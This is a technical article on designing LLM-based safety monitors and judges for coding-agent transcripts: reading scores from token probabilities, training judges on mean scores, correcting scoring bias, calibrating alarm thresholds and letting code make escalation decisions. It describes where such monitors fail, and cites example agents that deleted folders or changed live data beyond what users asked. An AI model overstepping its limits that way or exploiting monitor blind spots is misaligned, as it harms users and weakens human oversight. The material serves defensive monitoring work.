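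Kreitner and colleagues' tests of larger models suggest that the encoding is often not the main obstacle even before that point. They gave 500 questions of each type to eight models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. With reasoning switched off, Llama 4 Maverick found the largest or smallest number 99.4% of the time but put a number in the right range only 76.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 99.8% and 81.4% on the same two tasks. Every model with a reasoning setting got at least 99.8% of the ranges right at the highest setting.

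Yet the much smaller models that Kreitner and colleagues trained themselves got 99.3% of the ranges right with ordinary three-digit tokens, so tokens of that general kind can't be what held the larger models back. The small models had the advantage of training on millions of similar questions. The larger ones may have read the numbers correctly and then lost track of which letter stood for which range, a mistake that no encoding of numbers would prevent.

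The gap is wider when a decision involves costs. The seven small models that could pay for an expert's help compared numbers almost perfectly but often chose the worse action. A better encoding might have helped them learn to subtract the expert's cost, but they would still have needed to learn that the task required it.

Even in plain arithmetic, better encodings don't guarantee that a model learns a general rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tried six ways of helping models add numbers longer than those in their training data. Many extended the range in which the models succeeded, some by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. A monitor trained on scores with two decimal places may fail in the same way if software starts passing it unrounded averages.

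Researchers have tested number encodings on few tasks that resemble judging, with modest results. Golkar and colleagues used their models' final hidden states to predict whether a weather station stood on land or at sea. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, xVal scored 0.62 and two text-based encodings scored 0.60 and 0.58. Zhou and colleagues report that FoNE did better than other encodings at sorting cases into two classes by a fixed formula based on three whole numbers. This task resembles applying a threshold rule but involves no conflicting evidence. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) feeds prices into a language model as waves like FoNE's to recommend products. The price is one consideration among several, as a risk score would be for a monitor.

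A developer could test this more directly by fine-tuning two copies of an open monitor on the same transcripts, with a value marker added before each number for only one copy. Each transcript would include another monitor's score, set to 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 in different runs. In separate prompts, the developer would ask each copy to repeat the score, compare it with 0.7, and decide whether to escalate the case. If the marker improved the first two answers but the decisions still barely changed with the score, the developer would do better to train the decision itself or move it into code than to improve the encoding.

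## Reading scores from probabilities and doing arithmetic in code

If models misread numbers or weigh them badly, a developer can give them fewer numbers. Software can calculate a judge's score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, which carry more information than the single digit it writes. Software can also average and compare the scores, then give the next model a decision instead of a number. Neither change helps if the judge has misunderstood the transcript.

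### The scores a judge almost gave

Just before a judge writes its score, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Software can pick out the tokens that stand for scores and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the judge's *score distribution*. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5. At temperature 0 it writes the most likely score, 3, but the mean is

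0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.85.

With an alarm threshold of 4, neither the written 3 nor the 3.85 sets off the alarm, although 3.85 is close to the threshold and the judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 4 or 5. A developer who cares mainly about the threshold could have software add up the probabilities of all scores at or above it and raise the alarm when the total exceeds 50%.

Reading scores from probabilities is simplest when each score is a single token. On a scale of 1 to 10, a judge with single-digit tokens writes 10 as 1 and then 0, so the probability of the token 1 covers both the lowest score and the highest. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids this problem.

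*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score. Four LLM judges rated pairs of answers. A judge was right if it gave the better answer the higher score, and a tie counted as half right. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered two benchmarks and several ways of asking for a judgment.

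Most of the advantage came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o rated answers separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean identified the better answer 72% of the time. That should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, which is close to the measured advantage of 4.0 points. On the other pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The benefit is therefore clearest for ranking transcripts. The study didn't test fixed thresholds.

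A finer scale did not eliminate ties. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both items in 20% of pairs, probably because it assigned more probability to round numbers. In one test, it assigned an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and only 0.002 to each adjacent number.

### Reasoning narrows the distribution

Developers often ask a judge to reason step by step before it gives a score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this made the distributions much narrower. GPT-4o's typical spread (the standard deviation) was about 0.8 of a point on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The mean then had less to add, as these results for answers rated separately show:

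| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

They attribute this to the judge settling on one line of reasoning, which removes its initial uncertainty. But the study used only one reasoning prompt for each way of judging, and its judges are now older models. Most small judges did much worse without reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers directly. Apollo Research's monitors also rated coding-agent transcripts more accurately when they reasoned first, perhaps because finding the violation in a long transcript is the hard part. A developer should test a monitor with and without reasoning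 before deciding to remove it.

### An average can hide a split

Suppose a coding agent deleted a folder and the transcript leaves it unclear whether the user wanted that. A judge might give a 50% probability to a severity of 2, in case the user wanted the deletion, and 50% to an 8, in case the user didn't. The mean is 5, the same as for a judge that is certain of a moderate violation. Only the first case needs someone to find out what the user wanted, so the software should record the mean and the standard deviation, which is 3 points in the first case and 0 in the second.

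Reasoning could hide such a split completely. Once the judge has written that the user probably approved, nearly all the probability may move to a score of 2. Running the judge several times might reveal the disagreement, because some runs would reach the other conclusion.

Wang and colleagues found few two-peaked distributions on the nine-point scale, though they tested answers to ordinary requests, not ambiguous transcripts. A wide distribution was only a weak sign that people would disagree. When GPT-4o rated answers separately, the correlation between the width of its distribution and human disagreement was 0.21 to 0.24.

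### Training a judge on its average score

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, train a judge with the same kind of penalty as the squared version of number token loss. They add the squared error of the mean score to the ordinary loss:

loss = (mean score − right score)² − log(probability of the reasoning and the right score).

If the right score is 5, the judge with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on 3, 4 and 5 has a squared error of (3.85 − 5)² ≈ 1.32. If training moves 0.10 of the probability from 3 to 4, the mean rises from 3.85 to 3.95 and the squared error falls to 1.10. The ordinary loss on the score stays at −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39, because the probability of 5 hasn't changed. The ordinary loss is still needed, because a prediction split evenly above and below the right score can have a squared error of zero.

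TRACT trains in two stages. In the first, a small model learns from about 100,000 examples with reasoning and scores by GPT-4. The trained model then writes its own reasoning for every example, and the researchers replace its scores with GPT-4's. In the second stage, they train a fresh copy of the starting model on this new set.

The second stage matters because when the judge is used, it reads its own reasoning, not GPT-4's. After the first stage, the model's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the model's error was 0.45 both with the reasoning it had trained on and with reasoning it had just written.

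The results for Mistral 7B, averaged over four test sets, show what each part contributes:

| Reasoning in training | Loss | Score used | Correlation with reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | ordinary | written | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | with squared error | mean | 0.556 |
| its own | ordinary | written | 0.521 |
| its own | ordinary | mean | 0.617 |
| its own | with squared error (TRACT) | mean | 0.650 |
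| none | squared error only | mean | 0.623 |

TRACT beat standard training by 0.093, and by a similar margin with Llama 3.1 8B. But with the model's own reasoning and ordinary training, using the probability-weighted mean score instead of the written score added 0.096, and the new loss added another 0.033. Reasoning contributed little, since the version without it reached 0.623. A developer with access to the probabilities can therefore try the mean before trying special training.

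Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning so that the judge can also find better reasoning. The judge writes several pieces of reasoning about the same answer, and each earns a reward based on the score distribution that follows it:

reward = −(mean score − right score)² + log(probability of the right score).

One part of REAL's update makes reasoning that received a high reward more likely. The other adjusts the score probabilities directly, as TRACT does. Standard reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for the exact score and 0 for anything else, so when the right score is 5, a 4 and a 1 both get 0. It also gives the same reward to two attempts that both end in a written 5, even if their means are 4.99 and 4.70. REAL gives a higher reward to the attempt with the mean of 4.99.

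| Model | Regression-aware training on examples | Standard reinforcement learning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.626 | not tested | 0.710 |

The first column shows TRACT for the two smaller models and a one-stage version for Qwen3-32B. On the smaller models, REAL did slightly worse than TRACT on the test set most like the training data but better on the other three. A reward based on the squared error of the written score reached only 0.634 with Mistral, so the gain depends on using the distribution.

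We can learn little about thresholds from these correlations. With REAL, Mistral still missed the reference score by an average of 0.70 points on a five-point scale. Many of the reference scores also came from GPT-4, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a judge trained on biased scores will learn the bias.

### Measuring a judge's favourite numbers

To correct a judge's preference for certain scores, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, first ask it for a random number on the rating scale. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Software then reduces the probability of the judge's favourites:

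new probability ∝ old probability × (even share / probability in the random test)^*λ*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the judge in the example uses a five-point scale and, in the random test, gives 3 a probability of 0.40 and every other number 0.15. At full strength (*λ* = 1), its probabilities for 3, 4 and 5 change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.20, 0.47 and 0.33. The mean rises from 3.85 to 4.13 and crosses the threshold of 4.

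The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The better version of the method put the task's instructions before the request for a random number. These are the average rank correlations with the reference scores, with an older correction that measures the judge's preferences on empty inputs such as "N/A" for comparison:

| Task | No correction | Empty inputs | Random numbers |
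|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.138 |

Much of the large gain on similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models gained about 0.02 on average. On helpfulness, most of the models gave too many 3s but did not favour 3 in the random test, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The numbers a model favours when picking at random aren't always the ones it overuses when judging, and a developer needs examples with known scores to check whether they match.

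### When the service hides the probabilities

All these methods need token probabilities, which some online services don't provide. The simplest substitute is to ask the judge several times, with some randomness, and average the written scores. For the judge with a mean of 3.85, the average of eight scores would typically be off by about 0.28, and reducing that error to 0.10 would take more than 60 scores. Averaging even eight scores can be worthwhile, as Lail and Markham found with GPT-5.4.

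Asking the judge how confident it is does not replace the missing probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. The average correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its answer was only 0.135. Many models rated their confidence close to 10 out of 10 for nearly every answer, so the ratings did little to distinguish one case from another.

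### Letting code make the decision

Code can take over most of the arithmetic in the example of a monitor that reports a risk of 0.73:

1. The monitor lists the evidence, with message numbers, and rates the transcript from 1 to 9.
2. Code calculates the mean rating, for example 6.2, from the probabilities or from several runs.
3. Code looks up how often similar ratings were right in the past. If 219 of 300 checked transcripts rated between 6.0 and 6.5 contained misconduct, the risk is 219/300 = 0.73.
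4. Code compares 0.73 with the threshold of 0.7 and sends the case to a human reviewer.
5. The next model receives the evidence and the words "escalated: risk above the review threshold", and writes a briefing for the reviewer.

Code escalates the case, so the next model never receives the 0.73 and can't misread it or fail to act on it. Code should also escalate when the rating is missing or unreadable. The past transcripts in step 3 must contain about as much misconduct as everyday use does, or the 0.73 will be far too high or too low.

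Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. Small models earned more points when code decided whether they should answer or consult a stronger model than when they decided for themselves. The best evidence on thresholds comes from a monitor that applies a threshold to a single score.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks an output while a model is still writing it. After each step, a separate model (the verifier) estimates the probability that the output is safe, and code raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below a threshold.

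To set the threshold, they use past outputs that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. The developer chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, *ε*. If a threshold would cause *k* false alarms among *n* safe outputs, it qualifies only if

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

Code then picks the most sensitive threshold that qualifies. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the rule allows at most four false alarms. The added 1 accounts for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, no threshold can meet a 5% limit. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible samples, and a stricter version keeps it there with a chosen level of confidence.

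*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of this work, gives detection rates at a false-alarm limit of 20%. The comparison is with e-valuator, a more complex method that models how the scores develop over time:

| Outputs checked | Caught by the single threshold | Caught by e-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
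| Harmful single replies | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Conversations designed to provoke harm | 32% | 54% |

The single threshold usually raised alarms earlier. It did badly on the last task, where the verifier, Llama Guard, had not been trained to judge unfinished conversations. The choice of signal also made a large difference on maths. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when it used a trained verifier, but only about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities.

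A 20% limit on the false-alarm rate would be far too loose for most oversight. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contained misconduct, a monitor at that limit that caught 80% of them would raise 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a monitor can rank cases well and still give poor early warnings when the false-alarm limit is low.

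Some developers will care more about the cases their system accepts. *Taming Variability* (2025) calibrates a threshold for a judge's score, and code accepts only answers that score at or above it. The threshold is meant to limit the average severity of errors in accepted answers, which better suits a monitor that decides which actions an agent may take.

These guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the coding agents get a new tool, their harmless transcripts may look riskier, and the false-alarm rate will rise above the limit even if the threshold stays the same. Changing the verifier, its prompt or its rating scale can have the same effect. Someone has to keep labelling new cases, including some that the monitor passed, and reset the threshold when the error rates drift.

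### What a category throws away

Replacing a number with a category also discards information. Risks of 0.71 and 0.99 both become "above the review threshold", so a model can't use the category to decide which case a reviewer should see first.

A small experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggests that such details can matter when code combines several answers. They had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question in eight classification tasks 16 times, and code chose the final answer by vote. Suppose nine of the 16 answers are "safe" with a confidence of 4 each, and seven are "unsafe" with a confidence of 8 each. "Safe" wins a simple majority vote, but "unsafe" wins by 56 to 36 if code adds up the confidence scores.

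| How code counted each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 73.1% |
| 3, 2 or 1 votes for "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" | 75.3% |
| Its confidence score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

The scores did better than the three categories, but this may not be only because they are finer-grained. They also give the least confident answers less relative weight. An answer scored 1 gets a tenth as much weight as one scored 10, while an "uncertain" answer gets a third as much as a "very confident" one. Asking for confidence may also have changed the answers. The researchers present the result as an illustration from a single small model, not as evidence that the model's confidence is calibrated.

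Code can store the exact risk, sort the reviewers' queue by it and use it in later calculations, so a model doesn't have to read it. The next model needs only one category for each action it can take, such as "review now", "review today" and "record only", with each category defined in its prompt.

### Bad scores and missing context

Code can't repair a score that is wrong for a particular case. A table of past results gives every transcript rated 2 the same low risk, so the transcript of the agent that changed live data, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 2, would pass with the harmless ones. The table can correct for a judge that is usually too lenient, but it can't catch an occasional miss. That takes another source of information, such as a second monitor or random checks by people.

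Code also can't judge whether a user's message excuses a high score, but a developer can narrow the question. When a monitor reports a deleted folder, code could ask a model whether the user requested the deletion and require the model to quote the request. Code can then check that the quotation appears in a message from the user, so the model can't make up a message granting permission.

That still leaves cases in which the user asked the agent to "clean up" and it deleted more than the user probably meant. No fixed rule will cover every version of this request, so a person or a model has to interpret it. If a model does the interpreting, the developer can let it move a case to a more urgent category but never to a less urgent one. A mistake by the model can then waste a reviewer's time but can't cancel an alarm. However, people will still have to review the harmless deletions that the user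 did request.
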